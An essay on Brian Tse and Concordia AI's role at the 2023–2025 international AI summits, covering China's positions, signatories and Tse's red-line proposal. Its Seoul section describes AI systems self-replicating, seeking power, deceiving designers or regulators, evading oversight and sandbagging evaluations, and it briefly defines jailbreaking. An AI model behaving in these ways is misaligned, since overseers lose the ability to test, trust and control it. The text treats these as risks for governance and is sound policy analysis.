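# Brian Tse and Concordia AI at the International AI Safety Summits, 2023 to 2025

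## Who Brian Tse is and what the three summits were

Brian Tse is the founder and chief executive of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on the safety and governance of artificial intelligence (AI). He took part in the first three international AI summits. He attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, spoke in the ministers' session of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and joined events around the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. At these summits he did not represent the Chinese government, which sent its own officials.

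The first summit focused on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and those that may soon exceed them. The China specialist Jeffrey Ding told Henshall (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, that the United States and China are the two major developers of such models. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, invited China to the summit despite criticism from his predecessor, Liz Truss.

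### Tse and Concordia AI

Tse was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI, according to *Brian Tse* (2025), a profile for the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI). He is a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a Western research organisation, and a former senior adviser to the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups. He also co-edited a book on AI governance for Tongji University Press in Shanghai. According to GovAI's *Brian Tse*, a profile that looks older, his company was called Concordia Consulting, and he wrote the Chinese version of the OpenAI Charter, OpenAI's statement of principles, and advised AI authors on publishing in China. So he was already sharing work between Chinese and Western researchers before the summits.

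*AI Safety in China #1*, the first issue of Concordia AI's English-language newsletter, describes the organization's work as giving expert advice on safety and governance, supporting AI safety communities in China, and promoting international cooperation. In practice these overlap. On 10 June 2023, five months before Bletchley, Concordia AI co-hosted a full-day forum on safety and alignment (the problem of making AI systems act as people intend) at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of AI, a state-backed laboratory. Speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind appeared alongside researchers from Tsinghua and Peking universities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called in his speech for cooperation with China on reducing AI risks. Concordia AI also translated Chinese writing on AI risk for foreign readers, and led the English translation of a draft AI law by Chinese scholars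 for Stanford University's DigiChina project.

Tse's colleague at Concordia AI, Kwan Yee Ng, manages engagement with the United Nations, the summits and "Track II" dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from different countries, according to *Kwan Yee Ng*, a profile from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Ng also helped write the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, whose interim version ministers discussed in Seoul. Concordia AI therefore contributed to that meeting through both Tse's remarks and Ng's work on the report.

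Concordia AI stated in its first newsletter that it is an independent institution, neither affiliated with nor funded by any government or political group. It did not say there who does fund it. Tse himself holds some posts closer to official China. His biography on the event page *AI Governance in Singapore* lists him as a governance adviser to the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, and as an expert member of China's AI Industry Alliance. Four government departments directed the alliance's founding in 2017, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*. Expert membership does not make Tse a delegate of the state, and these posts do not contradict the funding statement, but Concordia AI's independence should not be taken to mean that it is distant from official China. An organisation that hopes to influence Chinese practice from Beijing probably needs some standing with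 such bodies.

The participant lists for Bletchley and Seoul place Tse's organisation, Concordia AI, under academia and civil society, and list China separately among the governments. The Bletchley list of confirmed attendees, which the UK government published as *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes 46 organisations from academia and civil society. The only other Chinese organisation among them is the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body. The Seoul list, in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), includes the same two Chinese organisations. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke for China at Bletchley. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing spoke for China in Paris, which he attended as President Xi Jinping's special representative, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

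### How a summit works

Each summit is centred on official government sessions. The UK government's programme for the Seoul summit, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), gives an example. On the first day, the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, and Sunak co-chaired an online session for leaders, in which a limited number of participants reported on how they were keeping the commitments they had made at Bletchley. On the second day, the two countries' technology ministers co-chaired a session in Seoul. The first half, on AI safety, covered the work of AI safety institutes (government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks), the interim scientific report, and what to do before the next summit. The second half covered wider effects of AI, such as energy use, jobs and disinformation.

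The ministers' session was open to invited people from industry, academia and civil society, and Tse spoke in its first half. The leaders' session was more restricted. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, China was invited only to the ministers' session, and the hosts were following the Bletchley invitation list.

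The hosts decide who comes to each summit. The official list for Seoul has nine academic and civil society organisations, down from 46 at Bletchley. Concordia AI described itself as one of ten at Seoul, but the discrepancy is trivial. The smaller guest list makes its second invitation a rather stronger sign of standing than its first.

Only governments signed the declarations, which are not binding. In the Bletchley Declaration, the first summit's statement on frontier AI risks, the signatories "resolve" to cooperate and to act "as appropriate", but they set no penalties and created no body to check compliance. The UK government announced the agreement on 1 November 2023, the opening day, while discussions with companies and outside experts were still going on. Governments had evidently settled the wording before most of these discussions took place, so a guest who wanted to change it would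 have had to reach the negotiators earlier.

In Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a separate set of promises to publish how they will measure the risks of their frontier models and to set thresholds beyond which they would consider those risks unmanageable. Three Chinese firms had signed by early 2025, according to Concordia AI.

The summits also had side events, which are meetings held near a summit in time and place but outside the negotiations between governments. Paris had about 100 of them over some ten days, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The French government organised some, and others were independent. At one, leading Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety & Development Association (CnAISDA), a network they described as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. CSIS found that discussion of frontier risks, including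 loss of human control, had largely moved to these events, while leaders in the main hall talked about investment and adoption. Side events appeal to an organisation such as Concordia AI, which has no vote on a declaration, because it can choose the subject and the guests.

### Dates, texts and signatories

The counts below follow the official lists of signatories and keep countries apart from the European Union (EU) and the African Union Commission.

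| | Bletchley Park | Seoul | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1–2 November 2023 | 21–22 May 2024 | 10–11 February 2025 |
| Hosts | UK | South Korea and UK | France, with India as co-chair |
| Aim | Shared understanding of frontier AI risks | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Innovation, access to AI and sustainability |
| Main text | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Declaration (leaders); Seoul Ministerial Statement (ministers) | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
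| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | Declaration: 10 countries and the EU. Ministerial Statement: 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| China | Signed | Signed neither | Signed |
| US and UK | Both signed | Both signed both texts | Neither signed |

Reports on Bletchley give either 28 or 29 signatories, depending on whether they count the EU. The official text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists 29 names as countries, one of which is the EU. CSIS correctly refers to "28 countries and the European Union" in its piece on Seoul and to 29 signatories in its piece on Paris. Henshall's "29 countries" is less precise, though a note to the declaration partly supports it by including international organisations acting within their powers in the word "countries". The UK government's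 press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), includes the EU in the 28 in a summary line but counts it separately in the next paragraphs. New Zealand, which was on the attendee list in 2023, joined the declaration only on 23 October 2024, so the total is now 29 countries and the EU.

China and the other signatories of the Bletchley Declaration accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through deliberate misuse or through problems in keeping the models under control. They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. They also agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in response, while allowing that national approaches might differ.

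Governments issued three texts at the Seoul summit, and China signed none of them. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' Seoul Declaration, according to the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*. The same eleven parties agreed to its annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which laid the groundwork for a network of AI safety institutes. CSIS reported that China was not invited to the leaders' session, which would largely explain why it did not sign these two texts.

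The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) names ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU in its opening paragraph. Of the 20 governments listed as taking part in Seoul, China is the only one missing from the statement. (Eight countries signed without appearing on the list.) In a note to its closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government wrote that China had attended in person and "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety", but it gave no reason for the missing signature. The same press release mentions China among the home regions of the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which could be mistaken for a signature by the Chinese state.

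The missing signature matters because the Ministerial Statement was the most specific of the summit texts on severe risk. Its signatories agreed to work towards shared thresholds at which a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without safeguards. Their two examples were meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and an ability to evade human oversight, for instance by deception or by a system copying itself. At the session that produced the statement, Tse urged ministers to agree on red lines, meaning AI behaviours or capabilities that should not be allowed. The statement was the closest thing to such an agreement, and his own government did not sign it.

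In Paris the positions reversed, and China signed the final statement while the US and the UK refused. The French text, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025), and the English version from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) list the same 60 signatories, though CSIS counted 61 and Concordia AI "60+". The US and the UK refused for reasons that had little in common. A British spokesperson complained of too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little attention to national security, while the US reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

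Most of the Paris statement concerns access to AI, jobs, energy and development, so the signatures don't show who cares most about AI safety. On safety, the signatories praised the two earlier summits, took note of the voluntary commitments launched there, and promised further work on transparency and on risks to the integrity of information. They said nothing about catastrophic harm or thresholds. China raised the rank of its envoy from a vice minister at Bletchley to a vice premier in Paris, which Concordia AI read as a significant step up in diplomatic engagement. That seems a fair reading of Chinese interest in AI diplomacy, but the higher rank is weaker evidence of interest in the specific risks that Bletchley was about.

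### Where the evidence comes from

Most accounts of what Tse and Concordia AI did at the summits come from Concordia AI itself, chiefly from its newsletter. Official documents confirm the outline. The UK lists show that the organisation attended Bletchley and Seoul, and in which category, but they do not name individuals, so the evidence that Tse himself was at Bletchley comes from Concordia AI. The claim that he gave other attendees a copy of its 2023 report on AI safety in China also comes from Concordia AI, in a later edition of that report. The published version of his Seoul remarks is the organisation's own "lightly edited" transcript.

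There is no particular reason to doubt this account, since the newsletter names co-hosts and fellow participants who could contradict it, and it agrees with official texts where they overlap, as on who signed at Bletchley. The newsletter is good evidence of what Concordia AI did and said, but much weaker evidence of what effect it had. An organisation that depends partly on its access has an interest in presenting that access as useful, and it cannot see what ministers did with its advice. Better evidence of effect would have to come from the people Tse was addressing, or from later government texts that took up his proposals.

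## Bletchley Park: explaining China's position to other participants

On 23 October 2023, nine days before the Bletchley summit opened, Concordia AI published *State of AI Safety in China*, an English-language report of about 160 pages. Tse shared it with others at the summit. Its broad message was that Chinese officials and scientists paid more attention to the dangers of advanced AI than foreigners assumed. The timing was good, because British politicians were still arguing over whether China should attend.

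### What Tse did at the summit

Tse attended at the hosts' invitation as one of a few Chinese guests from outside the government. According to Concordia AI, the others represented the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies. The UK government's list of attendees also includes both companies.

Tse's remarks in the meetings are undocumented. On the first day the participants divided into eight roundtables, on subjects such as misuse, loss of control and the duties of AI developers. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) includes summaries of the discussions, but these name only the chairs and do not attribute points to individuals, so the absence of Tse's name does not mean that he was silent. Another Chinese guest, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, chaired the roundtable on unpredictable advances in AI and also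 gave closing remarks, according to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*.

It is not known how many people at the summit took a copy of the report or read it. An updated edition published a week before the Seoul summit, Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), reports that Tse's team had also briefed more than a dozen organisations on its findings, including the Brookings Institution, CSIS, the Tony Blair Institute, Google DeepMind and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Brookings, Google DeepMind and the Frontier Model Forum had all been on the Bletchley list. The briefings were probably the more useful channel, since they required an audience willing to listen.

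### How the report makes its case

In a 2024 article for The Diplomat, *To Prevent an AI Apocalypse, the World Needs to Work With China*, Tse and two colleagues wrote that the report covers domestic governance, diplomacy, technical research, expert views, AI companies' self-governance, and public opinion. None of these directly shows what the Chinese leadership intends, so the report collects enough signs of concern to make it hard to believe that the leadership is indifferent.

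Some of the signs deserve more weight than others. Kwan Yee Ng made a similar point about policy in *AI Policy in China* (Ng, 2024), a talk based on the 2024 edition, where she arranged Chinese measures in layers from binding regulations down to softer ones. A binding rule is better evidence of the government's priorities than a speech because it imposes costs on companies that the government also wants to succeed, but the rule's purpose still matters.

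Concordia AI described, for example, a draft Chinese standard from October 2023 on the security of generative AI. Testers would check 4,000 items of a model's training data by hand, and at least 96% would have to pass. They would also ask the model 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers would have to be acceptable. The draft listed 31 problems, including discrimination, infringements of legal rights and content that violates "socialist core values". Concordia AI acknowledged that none of this was aimed at frontier risks, but said that regulators could later use the same methods for them. That is true, but it doesn't show that the Chinese state planned to do so.

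New rules on ethics reviews were more relevant to frontier risks. Ten government departments required institutions working in ethically sensitive fields to set up review committees of at least seven people. Outside experts must also review some projects before development starts, including highly autonomous decision-making systems that pose risks to safety or health. Reviews at the research stage were unusual in Chinese AI regulation, and Concordia AI cautioned that their importance would depend on enforcement.

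Others can check the method that the 2024 edition used for technical research. Concordia AI collected papers from April 2023 to May 2024 with substantial contributions from Chinese authors, and kept only those about frontier models. It found nearly 15 a month over the last six months, up from an average of 6 a month over the previous seven. To identify the main research groups, it looked at the last two or three names on each paper, which usually belong to the people who guided the work. A group qualified if at least one of its researchers held that position on three or more papers. Eleven groups qualified, compared with 13 in the 2023 edition, which used a looser standard.

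These figures show that Chinese researchers were doing more and more work on frontier safety. They are much weaker evidence about the government. One of the eleven groups belonged to Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia, and the relevant ByteDance researchers were based in the United States. There is also no comparison with the growth of AI research as a whole, so it isn't clear that safety was gaining a larger share of researchers' attention. Concordia AI is also active in the field it measures. A week after the first edition appeared, a team led by senior Chinese scientists published a large survey of alignment research that Tse, Ng and another colleague had helped write.

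Expert opinion is a little closer to government. In October 2023 four Chinese academics, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, joined 20 others in writing a paper that warned humans could irreversibly lose control of AI systems. Two of the four, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi, also sat on the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance. Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security in Washington, told Henshall he would not be surprised if the Chinese signatories had cleared the paper with officials first. Drexel was guessing, but if he was right, the paper is some evidence that the government tolerated such warnings.

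The evidence is weakest on public opinion. The 2023 edition described the available surveys as outdated and often imprecise. In a 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Tse again spoke of "limited samples", which suggested that people in China expected AI to do more good than harm and saw even existential risks as largely controllable.

### China's part in the summit

The dispute over China's invitation was about whether a rival government could be a useful partner on safety. According to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), Truss wrote to Sunak urging him to reconsider and to work with allies instead of "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy". Sunak replied that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage "all of the world's leading AI powers". A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, called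 the invitation politically difficult but correct. China also had reason to hesitate after the United States tightened its controls on exports of advanced AI chips on 17 October, and Chatham House thought on 30 October that China might still withdraw.

China attended, and Wu Zhaohui spoke at the opening session, on the same stage as the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. He called for better management of AI's risks, for keeping AI under human control and for a greater voice for developing countries. He said China was "willing to enhance our dialogue and communication in AI safety", in the official translation that Reuters quoted. He also said that countries of every size had equal rights to develop and use AI, which Drexel took as a complaint about the chip controls.

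Wu also defended the open release of AI models, which allows anyone to download and modify them. At the roundtable Yi Zeng chaired later that day, participants cautioned that nobody can withdraw an open model with dangerous capabilities once a developer has released it. China's interests in access to the technology and in safety were already in some tension at the first summit.

China's role on the second day was less clear. Sunak chaired a meeting of what Britain called "like-minded" governments, attended by the American vice president and the president of the European Commission. Britain did not list China as a participant, and Wu did not appear in the group photograph. The following day China's science ministry said that he had attended, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). Britain did not deny this, but a spokesperson declined to comment on individual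 countries, so the ministry is the only source for the claim. Reuters suggested several reasons for the silence, including Wu's junior rank and a wish to show a united front.

More importantly, Reuters reported that China did not back that day's agreement on testing AI models, and that its science ministry declined to explain why. China did sign the Bletchley Declaration, which contains general principles, but the testing agreement was more practical. China's absence from the Seoul Ministerial Statement six months later fits the same pattern, although two cases are not many, and it is unclear in either case how much the hosts wanted China's signature.

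Concordia AI wrote after the summit that China's participation and signature demonstrated an "appetite in China to engage globally on AI issues". The evidence supports this modest claim. China sent a vice minister two weeks after new American chip controls, even though some British politicians did not want him there. Concordia AI went further in the 2024 edition, citing the declaration, a joint statement with France and a planned dialogue with the United States as signs of "a growing convergence of views on AI safety among major powers". This is harder to accept, because governments can agree to talk without agreeing on what to do, and China did not join in on testing, the most concrete matter at Bletchley.

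### The argument for working with China

Tse made the fullest version of his argument in February 2024, in a Diplomat article he wrote with Ng and Jason Zhou, another colleague at Concordia AI. They argued that the risks of AI cross borders, because people could use frontier models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons, and more advanced models might escape human control. Countries therefore could not deal with these risks while one of the leading AI powers was absent. The three saw the belief that AI development is a zero-sum contest as the obstacle to cooperation, and quoted Mark Esper, a former American defence secretary, who had called the race "existential". Their report was meant to correct that belief. They concluded that China had "the desire, foundation, and expertise" to cooperate.

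They proposed four kinds of cooperation:

- **Joint measures.** Governments would decide which safety standards should be international, how to treat open models, and in what circumstances developers should slow down or pause.
- **Shared lessons from regulation.** The authors saw similarities between a proposal by two American senators and a Chinese expert draft of an AI law, both of which included licensing, a national oversight body and the reporting of incidents.
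- **Technical research.** Laboratories or governments would commit at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and governance.
- **Shared benefits.** AI developers would help poorer countries to use the technology safely.

Much of this had already appeared in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #5*, published soon after Bletchley, which suggested international standards, safety funding and lessons from regulation as subjects for talks between the United States and China. Concordia AI admitted that it did not know which projects were most likely to succeed.

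In a May 2024 Carnegie Council podcast with Tse, *The State of AI Safety in China*, Ng asked how much China cares about frontier risks and whether it will take meaningful action on them. The two questions are separate because a government may care about a risk and still refuse to limit itself while a rival goes ahead.

By 2025 Tse was making a different argument. His opinion article for TIME, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* (Tse, 2025), attacked the idea that the United States can neglect safety because China does. He quoted Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who had said at Davos that a driver cannot accelerate with confidence if the brakes are not under control. As evidence of China's attention to safety, Tse cited a study session on AI that Xi Jinping held with the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, and a national emergency plan that now listed AI safety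 alongside pandemics. He added that Chinese regulators required safety assessments before release and had removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market.

The 2025 argument assumes less about China than the 2024 argument for cooperation, which requires that China will negotiate limits and keep to them. In 2025, Tse only had to show that China was not racing ahead without restraint to argue that Chinese carelessness did not excuse American carelessness.

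### Rivalry, delay and the nuclear comparison

Drexel doubted that cooperation would follow from Bletchley. He told Henshall that American diplomats had tried to separate common problems such as climate change, space debris and biological risks from the wider rivalry with China, and that they believed China "chronically subordinates" such problems to its manoeuvring against the United States. Drexel also thought China might benefit from safety talks without believing in them, at the very least by gaining time to develop its own AI.

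The first objection is the stronger because it concerns past behaviour, although Drexel presented it as the American perception, and Chinese diplomats would presumably have complaints of their own. Wu's speech gives it some support, since he raised the right to develop AI at a meeting about safety. The claim that China was buying time is harder to assess, because signing the declaration is consistent with both sincere concern and delay. But the declaration did not require any American company to slow down, and the US government kept its chip controls, so it is hard to see how China could have gained much time by signing.

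Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, answered the broader pessimism with a historical example. He pointed out to Henshall that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, although nobody would have called their relations good. Rivalry alone does not make agreement impossible, because rivals can cooperate on a narrow common interest without settling anything else.

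But the comparison supports only part of what Tse and his colleagues wanted. The 1968 treaty mainly stopped other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and it relied on international inspectors to do so. It did not cap the two superpowers' arsenals. The closest equivalent in AI would be an agreement to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and criminals. China has expressed interest in this through the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced two weeks before Bletchley and which calls for joint work against misuse by terrorists and organised crime. A mutual promise to slow or pause frontier development would be much harder, because each country would have to restrain itself and know that the other was doing the same. Even the easier agreement would have to deal with open models, which China favours and which make capabilities available to everyone.

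### Whether China takes AI safety seriously

China does regulate AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), China has issued more than half a dozen binding national regulations and for four years had the most burdensome AI rules in the world, while largely catching up with the United States in the technology. Its regulators make companies vet training data and models extensively before release. This fits Tse's point that a country can control AI and still develop it quickly, although Carnegie did not credit the rules with China's progress.

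Much of that regulation had purposes other than frontier safety. Carnegie found that the first rules were meant to protect the censorship system. The government later added concerns such as labelling AI-generated content, psychological harm and job losses. The evidence is also harder to interpret because the Chinese term *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security". Concordia AI explained this carefully and left security out of its report where it could, but the distinction is easily lost in public argument. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined standards due to take effect that November and concluded that Chinese "AI safety" is a Party-led project that "puts political security first". Tse's counts of standards issued or products removed therefore showed that the state enforces its rules, but not that it was acting against the dangers discussed at Bletchley.

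The official position on those dangers was less settled. Premier Li Qiang spoke at Davos in January 2024 of red lines that AI must not cross. That August, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) judged that safety had risen on Beijing's agenda but remained tied to geopolitical competition. More telling evidence comes from Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, which reported a finding that weakened Concordia AI's own case: a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of highly advanced AI, but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* described Chinese efforts against catastrophic frontier risks as "zygotic", meaning barely begun.

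The case has become stronger since then. In September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had identified loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks. This is better evidence than Tse had at Bletchley, where he could point to a vice minister's speech and to rules that regulators might one day adapt, but it is still not a binding limit on frontier models.

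It is still unclear whether China would accept such limits together with the United States. The government dialogue that Tse and his colleagues were counting on in early 2024 met that May and then stopped for two years, which Tse called a missed opportunity. He noted that no second meeting took place under President Biden and that President Trump's intentions were unclear. The gap alone does not show which side was less willing. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to establish a new dialogue, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects each country to make the most important safety decisions internally, out of self-interest. It sees engagement as a way to make both countries' systems safer and to let each know what precautions the other takes. Tse's report partly served this last purpose at Bletchley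 by telling foreigners about China.

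## Seoul: the proposal Tse put to ministers

Tse, one of the few guests from academia and civil society, addressed the ministers on 22 May 2024. He commented on the interim International Scientific Report, which was on the agenda. His colleague Ng had helped to write the report, a survey of the evidence by experts from many countries.

According to Concordia AI's transcript, Tse began with the report's conclusion that the future of general-purpose AI is "remarkably uncertain", with very good and very bad outcomes both possible in the near future. He argued that because the stakes were high and progress might be exponential, governments should apply the precautionary principle, which means acting against a serious possible harm before there is proof it will happen. He therefore considered it urgent to agree on international red lines, which he described as "risks that may be intolerable to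 the international community". He set out three "pillars": defining the red lines, testing continuously for signs that a model is approaching one, and preparing responses.

Tse needed to argue more fully that uncertainty justifies red lines. Precaution could equally justify a general slowdown or more research. Red lines are a middle course, since they leave developers free to do anything short of them. But they require governments to know in advance which dangers matter most, which is hard if the future is as uncertain as the report found. Continuous testing partly solves this problem because governments could revise the lines as results came in.

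### The red lines

One of the two starting points Tse offered ministers was the Bletchley Declaration, which he asked them to reaffirm. He said its particular concerns were "large-scale disinformation, cybersecurity, and biosecurity", a slightly loose paraphrase in which "large-scale" is his addition. In the text published by the UK government, the signatories are "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they mention disinformation as an example of a risk that frontier AI may amplify.

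Tse also didn't mention that the declaration's signatories, including China, had named problems of control, which he could have cited as common ground when he raised loss-of-control dangers next. But the declaration only lists worries and sets no limits, so reaffirming it would not have given ministers a red line.

His other starting point was much more specific. On 10 and 11 March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, met in Beijing. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*, 24 experts signed the resulting statement, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) they proposed five red lines:

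- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help.
- No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- No system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
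- No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross one of the other lines.

Most of these concern a system's capabilities, but the one on power seeking concerns its actions. Testers can look for a capability before any harm occurs, but banning it would also rule out a system that could copy itself but never tries to. Words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" would need measurable definitions before testers could apply them.

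Tse mentioned deception and autonomous replication from this list, but not how the scientists wanted to enforce the red lines. They had called for governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines, and countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met a common standard. These details were probably too much for a short speech to ministers who had not yet agreed on any red line, but without them Tse presented the easier half of the scientists' proposal.

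He also asked for the scientific report's section on dual-use science, meaning research with both peaceful and harmful uses, to cover chemistry and other sensitive sciences. It dealt only with the misuse of biology. The request was reasonable, since the Beijing statement already covered chemical weapons, as did the Ministerial Statement that came out of the session. Concordia AI had also reported eight days earlier that Chinese researchers were doing more work on the misuse of AI in biology and chemistry.

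### Testing in every major centre

Tse wanted an international network of testers in all the main centres of frontier AI development, so that governments would know if a model "anywhere in the world" was approaching a red line. This proposal is the strongest part of the speech because it doesn't depend on China's good intentions. A network that left out either of the two leading developer countries couldn't alert governments to dangerous models there.

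The point was also delicate in Seoul because China was not part of the previous day's agreement on a network of AI safety institutes. Tse said the testers could include national institutes "and other organizations working on safety testing from a public good perspective". That wording could cover Chinese bodies doing some of the same work under other names.

Tse told ministers that at least one major government-affiliated think tank and two government-funded laboratories in China were testing for threats such as cyberattacks and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. In notes to the published speech, Concordia AI identified them as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of AI. He added that several academic laboratories were examining model autonomy and the misuse of AI in science.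 Concordia AI cited two papers in support, both international collaborations. One included researchers from Microsoft's laboratory in Asia, and the other had authors from Yale, the US National Institutes of Health and Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

The examples show that China had institutions able to join a testing network, but not that those institutions were already testing for the dangers on the Beijing list. Jailbreaking tests measure how easily a user can get around a model's safeguards, which reveals little about whether the model can copy itself or deceive its developers. Chinese testing grew after the speech. In its review of 2024, Concordia AI counted more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations and at least three government-backed institutions that had published tests of frontier safety.

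### From a warning to a response

The last part of the proposal was a set of response protocols, which governments would agree on in advance and trigger when a model crossed a risk threshold. Tse suggested the protocols could require more safety research, assurances from the developer, and human oversight "until proven safe". Countries would share protocols for risks that affect the whole world, and poorer countries would get special support to build resilience.

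Suppose, for example, that governments have agreed to treat it as an early warning if a model copies itself to another machine without permission in at least 5 of 100 trials. A company tests a new model on a sealed network before release, and it copies itself in 12 of 100 trials. The company tells its national safety institute, which repeats the test, gets a similar result and alerts the institutes of other countries. Under the agreed protocol, the company then keeps the model off the internet, has staff approve the model's actions and pays for research into the cause. It can release the model only after the model falls below the threshold in new tests and outside experts accept the company's explanation.

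Tse outlined this procedure in his speech but did not settle who would choose the figure of five. The choice is partly arbitrary because no test measures the danger directly. RepliBench, a test from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the skills a model would need to replicate. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the five best models in the third quarter of 2025 were good at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access. A threshold based on the early steps might therefore have set off an alarm even if one based on the whole task did not. AISI also cautioned that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try.

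Researchers have disagreed publicly about this red line. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) was published in December of that year. Seven months later, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) concluded that none of the 18 models tested, from China, the United States and Europe, had crossed a red line, although some reasoning models had reached the warning zone for self-replication. Ministers who had agreed only that AI must not replicate itself would not have known which conclusion to act on.

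Verification is another gap. The company in the example has a financial reason to find fewer than five copies, and a foreign government has little reason to trust the company's own institute, especially if it already doubts the other country's motives. The model may also distort the result by "sandbagging", which means deliberately performing badly in an evaluation to hide what it can do. Shanghai AI Lab tested for this.

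A government would then have to make the company comply. Tse spoke of "mandating" safety measures, which a government can do only within its own jurisdiction. If the company were in a country that had not adopted the protocol, other countries could do little beyond pressuring that country's government or closing their markets.

Starting the protocol before release would matter most for open-weight models, which Wu had defended at Bletchley, because nobody can withdraw them afterward.

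### What companies had already promised

The day before Tse spoke, a group of companies had agreed to their own version of much of what he proposed. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised to set thresholds for severe risks, monitor how close their models came to those thresholds, and decide in advance what to do if a model reached one. These promises correspond roughly to Tse's red lines, early warnings and response protocols.

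The companies went further than Tse on one point, promising not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. None of the responses he listed included stopping.

The main difference is that each company sets its own thresholds, whereas Tse wanted international red lines. The company should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but it makes the decision, judges the results and carries out the response. This answers every question that Tse left open, but it gives outsiders little protection because a company under commercial pressure can loosen its own thresholds. The two approaches could still fit together. The companies also agreed that their thresholds should align with any relevant international agreement that their home governments had joined, so their commitments already allowed for a red line agreed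 by ministers.

Zhipu, a Beijing developer now called Z.AI, was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached others beforehand. The signatories were supposed to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed 12 published policies, none of them from a Chinese company.

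In December 2024, 17 Chinese firms signed a separate set of promises, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. The firms agreed to set up safety teams, to have specialists attack their models to find weaknesses before release, to protect their data and infrastructure, and to be open about what their models can and cannot do. Singer found some of the wording so close to the Seoul commitments that he thought Seoul had directly inspired it.

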